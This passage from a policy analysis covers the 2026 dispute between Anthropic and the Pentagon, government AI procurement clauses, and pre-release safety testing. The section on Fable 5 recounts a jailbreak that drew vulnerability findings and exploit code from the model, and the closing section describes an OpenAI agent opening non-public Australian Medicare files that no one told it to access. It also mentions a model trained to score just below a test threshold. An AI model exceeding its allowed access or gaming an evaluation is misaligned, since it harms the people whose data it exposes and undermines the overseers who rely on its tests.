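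None of the three disputes produced a lasting appeals court ruling on what a government may demand of a technology company. Apple's dispute ended before the courts settled it. Anthropic has lost once on appeal. Unless the full D.C. Circuit changes that result, the next company to refuse the Pentagon's terms will start from a weaker legal position than Apple or Google did.

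## Has the 2026 dispute changed what AI companies promise?

A dispute between one department and one company can change what an industry promises in at least four ways. A rival can accept the terms the first company refused. Officials can turn those terms into a standard clause and write it into other contracts. Other companies can adopt the disputed red lines because the public now knows about them. Employees and customers can also punish a company for backing down.

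Each of these happened to some degree in 2026, but it's hard to tell which changes came from the dispute because some were already under way. Hegseth had ordered the "any lawful use" clause before his ultimatum, and people inside Anthropic had been arguing for about a year over the company's promise to pause development.

### A rival accepts the refused terms

The evidence is clearest for this route. OpenAI and xAI had agreed to lawful-use terms by the day of the blacklisting, Google followed in April, and by May eight companies had agreements that allow "lawful operational use". Any company that wants to sell to the Pentagon now competes with suppliers that have already accepted such terms.

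OpenAI says it had stayed out of classified work until then because it did not think its safeguards were ready. It presented its deal as stricter than Anthropic's, with "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments", and said it was still unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to improve its models' performance on national security work. The dispute gave OpenAI a reason to explain itself. Without it, the company might not have published any of these statements, which include promises outsiders can now hold it to.

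The dispute may not have caused the concession, because Hegseth's January memorandum applied to every supplier, and OpenAI, Google and xAI would have faced the clause anyway. In February they learned what could happen to a company that refused it.

### A clause spreads through government purchasing

In the January memorandum, the Department of War (2026) gave its procurement office until 8 July to add the clause to its AI contracts. Defense One (2026) took this to mean that the military's use of AI would have to meet only the legal standard that governs its use of force in general.

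Hegseth also wanted the newest models on Pentagon systems within 30 days of their public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion". A developer that wanted several months to test a military version would therefore be at a disadvantage, even if it accepted every lawful use. He told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't behave as people intend. He also ordered a "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive any requirement not set by statute.

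Civilian agencies buy AI under different rules, which began with Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI". The order's two principles are that language models should be truthful and admit uncertainty, and that developers should not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into their answers (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government*, 2025). *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) told agencies how to apply these principles. Russell Vought runs the Office of Management and Budget, which sets federal purchasing policy.

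Under Vought's rules, an agency must ask anyone selling it a language model for the developer's acceptable use policy, technical summaries of the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. The agency should therefore know about the developer's restrictions before signing, but the developer doesn't have to drop them. Vought exempted national security systems, though he encouraged agencies to apply the principles there too. Hegseth took a very different approach a month later.

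The rules could still put pressure on technical safeguards. An agency can ask which outputs a developer's safety filters block. It is also supposed to make compliance a condition of payment, so that it can end the contract if the seller refuses to correct a violation. An official who thinks a model's refusal to answer is ideological could use these powers to challenge how the developer trained it. The rules may not change much, however. Merve Hickok argues in Lawfare that they let vendors evaluate themselves and subject existing contracts to little scrutiny. But agencies are applying them. The Department of Energy (2026), for example, issued its own instructions in May.

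#### The General Services Administration's clause

On 6 March, a week after it removed Claude from its platform, the GSA proposed a clause much closer to the Pentagon's. Contracting officers were to put the clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), into contracts for AI capabilities. Sellers would have had to license their systems to the government "for any lawful Government purpose". *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), an objection by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes the draft's description of this licence as "irrevocable". The clause would also have overridden the seller's terms of service, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). A civilian agency could have ignored a developer's usage policy without negotiating over it.

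Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes the Anthropic dispute as background to the draft clause. The timing suggests a link, but the draft's heading is dated February 2026, so officials had probably started writing it before Trump's order.

Industry objected strongly. GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* reports that the GSA postponed adding the clause to its main government-wide contracts. The GSA then rewrote the clause, and Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) compares the two versions. The June version lets the government use a model only for the purposes in the contract and only with commercially available features. The government must give a company written notice and a chance to fix the problem before charging it for replacing a model that breaks the "woke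 AI" principles. Developers also don't have to hand over source code or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

The revised clause's duties would still pass down the supply chain to developers that may have no direct contract with the government (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). The clause was a proposed rule, with comments due in early August.

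The GSA's retreat shows that companies can resist a purchasing term without a public fight if many of them object during an ordinary comment period. But the industry also complained about intellectual property, foreign components and liability. The revised clause protects usage restrictions mostly as a side effect, because the government would buy the product roughly as other customers do.

#### The president's June memorandum

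The rules for national security moved in the opposite direction that month. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, Trump told military and intelligence agencies to buy from many suppliers and to make sure that no company has "the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on, without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions of up to a year for purposes such as testing or sharing threat intelligence, but must report each exception to two of the president's advisers.

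Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets this as an order to drop AI companies that "wish to limit how the government uses their products". The text is narrower and doesn't mention usage policies. A written ban on mass surveillance does not by itself enable a company to prevent anything, but being able to switch off its service does, as does running a classifier between the user and the model.

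Read literally, the memorandum conflicts more with OpenAI's arrangement than with Anthropic's, because OpenAI says it can update its safeguards at any time, while Anthropic cannot alter a deployed model. The Pentagon could resolve the conflict by approving OpenAI's changes in advance, or it could demand control of the safeguards. Google has already agreed to adjust its safety settings on request, according to Axios. If other companies had to do the same, the memorandum would weaken technical safeguards more than the lawful-use clause has.

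A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the memorandum as an attempt to redefine the government's relationship with the leading labs, after an episode that showed the government would not accept suppliers' independent red lines. The privacy group EPIC says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. Trump did forbid agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but the ban does not cover lawful surveillance, which was Amodei's concern.

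### Other companies copy a red line

OpenAI's red lines include both uses that Anthropic refused to allow, and OpenAI says that several other leading labs generally share its limits. Google provides stronger evidence of a change, because it signed a contract that mentions both uses a little over a year after it deleted the weapons and surveillance limits from its AI Principles. The most likely explanation is that after February 2026 no large lab wanted to sign a military contract that didn't mention them.

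The companies don't mean the same thing by these limits, though. Anthropic's limits caused the dispute because they applied even where the law did not, and its rivals adopted the wording but mostly left that out.

OpenAI's amended surveillance clause is an exception. If OpenAI can enforce it, the public argument led to a restriction on surveillance that goes beyond the law, which is the kind Anthropic had asked for.

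It's also possible that the labs held these views all along. Altman had backed Anthropic's position before he signed, so publicity may have revealed a norm that already existed. If a company gave up money to keep such a limit, that would be better evidence of a norm than any wording. Google left the Pentagon's drone swarm contest in February, but nothing connects that decision to Anthropic's dispute.

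### Employees and customers object

Many OpenAI employees supported Anthropic's refusal in the open letter "We Will Not Be Divided", and staff from OpenAI and Google later supported Anthropic in court briefs. Claude overtook ChatGPT in Apple's app store. OpenAI amended its agreement on 2 March, within three days of announcing it.

That amendment is the best evidence that this route works. Facing criticism from its own staff, its users and outside lawyers, OpenAI went back to the Pentagon and got better wording. Nobody can say which group mattered most. But OpenAI kept the deal and its "all lawful purposes" clause.

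Google's staff achieved less. Their letter against the company's classified agreement had about a quarter as many signatures as the 2018 letter against Project Maven, and it didn't stop the deal.

The evidence about customers is thin. An app ranking measures downloads over a few days and doesn't show whether people kept using the app or paid for it. Anthropic's revenue growth isn't conclusive either, because most of it came from businesses that may have had no opinion about the Pentagon.

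Customers also seem to notice some retreats much more than others. Anthropic weakened its best-known promise about developing dangerous models in the same week that people praised it for refusing the Pentagon, and its sales show no sign of harm. Most people can understand a refusal to build autonomous weapons more easily than a promise about safeguards for models that don't exist yet, so public pressure probably protects simple promises better than technical ones.

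Employees are better placed to notice a technical retreat, if the company lets them. Anthropic committed, in the same policy that weakened the promise, to show staff unredacted reports on its models' risks, accept anonymous complaints, and not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns.

### Anthropic's weaker promise to pause

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* presented the change as following the Pentagon's pressure campaign.

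Earlier versions of the policy used if-then rules, which required Anthropic to put stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a certain capability, such as giving significant help to someone making a biological weapon. Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless it could keep the risks below acceptable levels. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that this implied a promise to pause. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection, but the company did not correct people who thought the promise was binding.

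Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company is keeping its existing safeguards against its models helping people make chemical and biological weapons. Stronger measures, such as security that could stop a state from stealing a model, are now recommendations for the industry. The company has also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a "roadmap" of safety goals that it will grade itself on but doesn't treat as binding.

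Anthropic would still delay a model in two situations, both involving systems that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. It would delay if it had a clear lead and could not yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained. It would also delay if all its competitors could make such a case and it could not match them. But its policy does not promise a delay if rivals are close behind and careless, a situation Anthropic considers likely enough to plan for.

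#### Did the Pentagon cause the change?

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the new policy: tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, the political climate is hostile to regulation, and a single company can't easily meet the strictest requirements. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* reports.

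Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year, gives a fuller account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He thought some of the old rules had pulled safety staff away from more useful work. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might cross the next thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to build the required defences in that time without something like a pause, possibly for years. He worried that this prospect was distorting the company's assessment of its own risks, since a company that has to stop when a model crosses a threshold has a strong reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it.

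No public evidence shows that the Pentagon caused the change. The ultimatum itself almost certainly didn't, because Anthropic published the policy the same day, along with a roadmap and its first risk report, and its board has to approve revisions. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of Claude, and a promise about pausing development didn't prevent that. Two days after the ultimatum, Amodei refused to drop those limits. A company spokeswoman also said the change was unrelated to the Pentagon talks.

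Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which would be reluctant to admit that it had given in. The dispute had been going on for months when Anthropic released the policy, so it could have influenced the timing or the leaders' willingness to approve it. That is speculation, and the account of a year's work fits the facts better.

Indirect government influence is easier to find. Anthropic wrote that federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, so it could not expect the law to make its rivals match its safeguards. Karnofsky gives this less weight. He says the poor prospects for regulation were already known, and that the main aim of changing the promise was to fix flaws in its design. Even so, the government probably did more to weaken the promise by not regulating Anthropic's competitors than by threatening Anthropic.

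#### How the new policy ties Anthropic to its rivals

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to think that an honest statement of limits was better than a promise the company would not keep. Their main concern for the industry is that other companies may copy Anthropic by weakening their own promises, but without adding the new reports. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, many of them modelled on Anthropic's. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* is harsher, saying that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind has a robust commitment against releasing a model it judges highly dangerous.

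The new policy also makes Anthropic's obligations depend more on what its competitors do. If government buyers reward speed, as Hegseth's 30-day criterion does, rivals have less reason to wait for better safeguards, and Anthropic is then less obliged to wait too. A procurement policy could therefore weaken a company's promise about AI development even if no official mentions that promise.

Good relations with the government could help AI companies secure their models. Anthropic cites a RAND report which concluded that protecting a model from the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. In the June memorandum, Trump told agencies to offer "willing" companies such help, including threat intelligence and assistance with vetting staff. A lab that has fallen out with the government may find it harder to get that help,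 and the exceptions for blacklisted companies last no more than a year at a time.

### The promises before and after

The table draws on the companies' documents and on reported contract terms. A change after February did not necessarily happen because of the dispute.

| Company and promise | Before February 2026 | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: use restrictions | Claude Gov's terms banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, among other uses | Keeps those two; offered to drop most others for the Pentagon |
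| Anthropic: technical safeguards | Classifiers and security controls against chemical and biological misuse | Commits to keep these or better |
| Anthropic: development promises | Implied that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, with an escape clause | Would delay only in situations that depend on its competitors; publishes regular risk reports |
| OpenAI: use restrictions | No contract for classified deployment | Accepts "all lawful purposes"; states three red lines; added a surveillance clause |
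| OpenAI: technical safeguards | Judged its safeguards not ready for classified work | Says it fully controls its safety stack, in the cloud only |
| Google: use restrictions | Had deleted its ban on weapons and surveillance uses in 2025 | Contract names both uses, but with "should not" and "appropriate" oversight |
| Google: technical safeguards | No public terms for the classified agreement, which came later | Reportedly adjusts safety settings at the government's request |
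| OpenAI and Google: development promises | Frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's | No robust bar on releasing highly dangerous models, according to the Center for AI Safety |
| xAI: all three | Prototype agreement with the Pentagon from July 2025 | Accepts all lawful uses; has agreed to evaluations by the US testing centre; contract terms unpublished |

### Did the common standard fall?

The dispute probably changed what AI companies promise for classified military work. The Pentagon has largely replaced Claude, whose terms forbade two uses even if lawful, with models from companies that accept lawful use as the general rule. Those companies had no classified terms of this kind to weaken, so the switch does not mean that each of them lowered its own standard. The Pentagon changed the terms it would accept from suppliers, and it had announced that change in January.

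The decline affected only some government purchasing. The GSA dropped its lawful-purpose licence, and Vought's rules still assume that developers will have usage policies.

The wording of OpenAI's and Google's contracts is some evidence that the dispute created a norm. Before 2026, a supplier could sell AI to the military without saying anything in public about surveillance or autonomous weapons, and that is now harder. The wording has some value because employees, journalists and members of Congress can quote it back to the company. But a norm against a lawful use needs at least one company that would refuse a paying customer over it, and so far only Anthropic has publicly done that at serious cost.

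The third possibility is that the dispute changed what companies write more than what anyone does. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon said it considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to use the system for it. If so, a surveillance clause forbids something the Pentagon would not have done anyway, and the Pentagon lost little by accepting OpenAI's version. Its refusal of Anthropic's version would then look like a dispute about who sets the limits on use. Nobody outside the government knows whether any supplier's model has done a weapons task that Anthropic would have forbidden.

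Congress could try to find out, but Trump has made that harder. On 20 November he ordered federal contractors to tell the White House immediately when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch. According to Crowell & Moring, contractors must also follow instructions to withhold any communications that the White House or the agency considers privileged. A committee that wants to compare an AI company's red lines with its military work may therefore have to argue with the administration before the company can answer.

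## Does cooperation on safety testing depend on good relations?

A government can learn about a new AI model's capabilities because the developer agrees to show them or because the law requires it. If Altman is right that good relations are critical, voluntary cooperation should suffer when relations break down. Anthropic's case can test this prediction, because the company spent most of 2026 suing the Pentagon while other parts of the government continued testing its models.

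### Voluntary review in the United States

By May 2026 the Commerce Department's testing centre, then still called CAISI, had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* reports that developers sometimes hand over a version with weakened safeguards so testers can see what the model would do for someone who bypassed them. Every major American lab took part, including Anthropic.

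On 2 June President Trump added a second channel. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he told officials to design a voluntary framework that would give the government up to 30 days' access to a "covered frontier model" before the developer shares it with other trusted partners, who would get it before the public. An earlier draft set this period at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. Trump also stated that nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing.

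The finished framework is secret, but people briefed on it described parts to Axios. It covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and doesn't clearly define either term. A model under review has to stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. That gives testers a realistic product but leaves the developer little time to change the model if testers find a serious problem.

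The government has good reason to keep the test itself secret, because a developer could train a model to score just below a published threshold, and an attacker could learn which abilities worry the government most. This doesn't justify hiding the rest of the framework, since rules on who gets early access would not help anyone attack a computer system. When the White House presented the framework to companies in August, it was unclear whether foreign governments could qualify as trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). A more serious gap is that the framework leaves out open models, which a developer can't withdraw once people have downloaded them.

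The best-known model to go through the review is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the first the company rated "critical" for cyber capabilities. Altman told Axios that the process was voluntary but that "we of course did it." He did not say how long officials had the model or what they found. It's hard to tell whether good relations explain OpenAI's cooperation. The company was on good terms with the administration, but it had also seen the government force a rival's models off the market in June. A company in that position might volunteer even if it disliked the officials involved.

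### Why did Claude Fable 5 go offline?

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of organisations that use it to defend their own systems. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received the order to keep both from foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut out all users because it could not reliably check their nationality in real time.

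A government asked for a suspension, but its letter did not demand the complete shutdown that followed. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The government may also have asked for more by telephone. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a source close to Anthropic who said that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes.

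The reason was the jailbreak that Amazon had reported. Its researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Administration officials believed the jailbreak gave users Mythos's full cyber abilities. Anthropic disagreed. In its tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost no ability they couldn't get from other models.

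Anthropic's comparison is specific enough for others to repeat, but the company ran it while trying to get its product back. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers agreed Fable's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments by then, so outsiders have only Anthropic's word for that. In the government's defence, Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that Anthropic itself had decided the model was too dangerous to release without safeguards, so officials had reason to worry about a way round them.

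Bad relations probably affected how the government responded. A senior administration official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" had led to the controls and that dealing with the company had created a lack of trust. Officials said Anthropic had brushed off their first concerns and claimed that Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to the company said there was no retreat, that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything, and that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

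*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in the same month, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and later approved a wider release. Anthropic received an order rather than a request, as Altman's argument would predict. But the comparison is rough, because Fable was already in public use, so officials had less time to negotiate over it. OpenAI's release was also delayed, despite its good relations with the government.

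Anthropic had cooperated on safety testing before it launched Fable 5. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and the company's own teams had spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the US government's CAISI seems to have tested the model again days before it went offline, but that its findings had little influence. The decision to suspend access came out of a contest among cabinet members, presidential advisers and business leaders.

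Officials had also told Anthropic that this launch would be the first test case for the new executive order, according to Fox Business. Trump had given officials 60 days to design the framework, and Anthropic launched after seven days, so it had no procedure to follow. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the ban "chaotic" and thought it might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

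The Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" on 26 June, as Fortune (2026) reported, and lifted the controls on both models four days later. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

### What happened to cooperation during the lawsuits

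The department dropped its controls after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic published four commitments. It would expand designated agencies' early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, with its engineers working beside the government's evaluators. It would notify officials of significant jailbreaks and share its threat intelligence with them before publishing it. It would set up teams and provide computing power for joint research. It would also help write a voluntary industry standard. Anthropic says these commitments partly reflect work it was already doing.

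Cooperation on testing grew while Anthropic was suing the Pentagon. Anthropic says it began working closely with the government on the approach behind the executive order around late April, six weeks after it sued. It dealt with the Treasury, the Commerce Department, two White House offices and national security agencies. In August it was among the companies that reviewed the framework at the White House, according to Forlini (2026), a reporter at Fortune.

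The cooperation even extended to the Pentagon, whose NSA was using Mythos to conduct cyberattacks, according to a Financial Times report cited by the Center for AI Safety.

The cooperation survived partly because the dispute was about how the military could use Claude, and most of the testing was unrelated to that. Anthropic also had its own reasons to want government testing, as Amodei's June proposal for binding rules shows.

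Coercion is another explanation for Anthropic's cooperation, and it fits Altman's argument badly. Anthropic made its largest public offer of cooperation at the end of 18 days in which the government kept the company's best models off the market. Fear of another order may have motivated the offer as much as trust would have. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

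A company can give officials access without being candid with them. If it shares a model because officials could shut the model down, it has reason to answer their questions but also to keep quiet about problems they haven't asked about. Anthropic's promise to report jailbreaks quickly is meant to cover such problems, but outsiders can't tell what it would have volunteered if relations had been friendlier, so the events of 2026 can't settle this part of Altman's claim.

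Hostility did more visible damage to the government's own testers. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns was a respected technical leader and a former Anthropic researcher. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic, although CAISI had no part in their dispute.

In June officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. The order affected every lab, and it seems to have had more to do with rivalry inside the administration than with relations with any one lab. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was one of the officials who gave the instruction, and that some officials thought the executive order assigned a new group work that CAISI already did. Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI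 publish again, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

By November the centre still had no permanent head, and the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (Associated Press, 2026). Some critics fear that officials will alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and prominence. If the critics are right, good relations between the White House and the industry could also make testing less honest.

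### The accord and the outside evaluators

On 29 September, four days after the D.C. Circuit ruled against his company, Amodei signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed too, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign.

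In the one-page accord, each company promises to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and to prevent them from hacking into systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator must each check that this monitoring works. A board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

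Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that the accord has no formal means of enforcement. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the government doesn't appoint the auditor and that the signatories have not agreed on a common way of testing. A company could choose a lenient auditor and still comply.

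The government would also learn very little about any particular model from the accord, because the audit reports go to the company's own board. The accord could make a lab safer if the auditors are good and the board listens to them, but it adds nothing to pre-release review unless companies choose to share what they learn.

In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI, including its dealings with the companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* names Emil Michael and Andrew Ferguson among the other leaders. Michael, a Pentagon official, was still calling Anthropic a supply chain risk in late November. Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating several AI companies and is expected to compel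 documents and testimony from their executives. A lab that talks openly to the Force is therefore talking to people who may use what it says in a contract dispute or an investigation.

According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force must report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days. Counted from its announcement, the deadline is 1 February 2027. On 3 December its members met all six signatories of the accord, including Anthropic, and agreed the first deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company must form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have their board committees review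 compliance by the same day. None of these dates had passed by early December, so it is too early to say whether the accord works.

Anthropic and OpenAI had gone further earlier in September, when both pledged to host outside evaluators. An evaluator working inside a lab could notice things an annual audit would miss, such as a test that staff skipped because a launch was close. The value of such a pledge depends on whether evaluators can see models during training, choose what to test, and publish without the company's approval. In early December it was still unclear whether either company had kept its pledge in a way that met those conditions.

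The companies themselves don't present voluntary measures as enough. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the leaders of both companies again called for stricter rules on 30 November. They pointed to their own decisions to pause the testing and release of models that did not meet safety standards. Those pauses show that a lab will sometimes stop voluntarily, but the same executives decide when to resume.

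### Britain has access but no power to demand it

Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on companies' consent, but it appears to get more from them than its American counterpart, CAISI, does. Anthropic let it attack Fable's safeguards before launch. The institute has also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April but considered too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable describe several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, and none that CAISI found.

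Part of the difference is due to money. Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding. The Associated Press gives a higher funding ratio, but it leaves out a loan to CAISI. In either case, the British budget is between $80 million and $90 million.

The institute also has little power to hurt the companies it tests. It does not buy their models for the military, and the British government can't take an American lab's product off the American market. A developer that shows the institute an unreleased model risks an embarrassing report, but probably not the loss of its business. This suggests that separating the testers from the officials who punish companies may matter more for cooperation than good relations do.

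The institute can publish its own research, but it has access to unreleased models only because developers allow it. A developer that disliked a report could offer less time with the next model or refuse to switch off the safeguards for testing. The institute therefore has to consider its future access each time it decides how much to say in public. A testing body with a legal right to the model would risk less by publishing a blunt report.

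British access also depends on the US government. The June order covered all foreign nationals anywhere in the world, so, read literally, it applied to British testers too. A dispute between an American company and its government can therefore interrupt testing by an ally on good terms with both.

### Legal duties in Europe and Illinois

In the European Union, a developer must provide information to regulators regardless of how it views them. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and has since sent its first binding requests for information. If the answers are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access through an API or to the source code. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

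Even a company that resents the Commission has good reason to answer its requests. Developers that ignore a request or give misleading answers face fines of up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's sales passed an annual rate of $47 billion in May. For a full year at that rate, the maximum fine would be about $1.4 billion, seven times the ceiling of the Pentagon contract.

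Europe's system has its own weaknesses. The Act lets developers release a model without the Commission's approval, so officials may learn about a danger only after the public has the model. Officials who make a legal request also get answers only to the questions they ask. A hostile company can have its lawyers give accurate but narrow answers, whereas a cooperative engineer might mention a strange result that nobody thought to ask about. Officials therefore need enough expertise to ask good questions, which the power to fine companies doesn't give them.

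Illinois law requires audits of AI developers. The accord also calls for outside auditors, but a signatory can back out without breaking any law. The draft Great American AI Act, a federal proposal that Transformer describes, would require the most advanced developers to hire a licensed auditor but not to follow the auditor's recommendations. The audits would produce information about a company's safety work, and it would be up to customers, courts or regulators to act on it.

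Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler want to make pre-release review compulsory. Their bill of 10 November would require developers to give the NSA access to their most powerful models and information about their training, safety tests and release plans. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that the agency would have 30 days, and sometimes another 30, to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological dangers. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

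That last provision would have given Anthropic some protection in June, when it faced an order with no announced end date. But the bill would also give something like a veto to an agency inside the Pentagon, and a defense secretary who wanted to punish a lab could try to influence the agency's recommendations. Compulsory review makes good relations less important only if the law limits officials as well as the company, for instance by requiring officials to give technical reasons that a court can check.

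### The Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out long tasks on its own, opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

The delay consisted of the 32 to 91 days OpenAI took to discover the incident, depending on the exact dates in June and August, and the 10 to 40 days between the discovery and the notice. Goodwill and legal duties would affect these two periods differently.

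The first period could have been shorter only if OpenAI had monitored its agents better or the Australian authorities had monitored their own systems better. Neither goodwill nor a duty to report would have helped, because OpenAI can't report an incident it doesn't know about.

Goodwill might have shortened the second period, but there's little sign that a lack of it caused the delay. OpenAI had no quarrel with Australia comparable to Anthropic's with the Pentagon, and Altman had been telling governments they should work closely with the labs. The company may have had honest reasons to wait. It would have wanted to check its logs to see which files the agent had opened and whether it had kept copies, and a mistaken warning about health records could alarm millions of people. But OpenAI could have told officials privately on the first day that it was still investigating, and they could have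 started securing the files.

A legal deadline would probably have been more effective. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, a developer should send an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The same deadline in Australia would have brought the notice forward by five to 35 days. OpenAI could have argued that opening these files was not "serious", so the law would also have to define which incidents it covers.

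Ordinary data breach laws fit this case poorly. In Australia, the organisation that held the personal information generally has the duty to notify people of a breach. But when an AI agent gets into that organisation's systems, the agent's developer may be the only one that knows. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes guidance from American agencies, dated 16 October, that distinguishes ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which the computer system is the target, from "control incidents", in which the AI system is the source. In a control incident, an agent has taken significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. The guidance includes a stage for reporting such incidents, but it is voluntary, and it appeared five weeks after OpenAI had told Australia.

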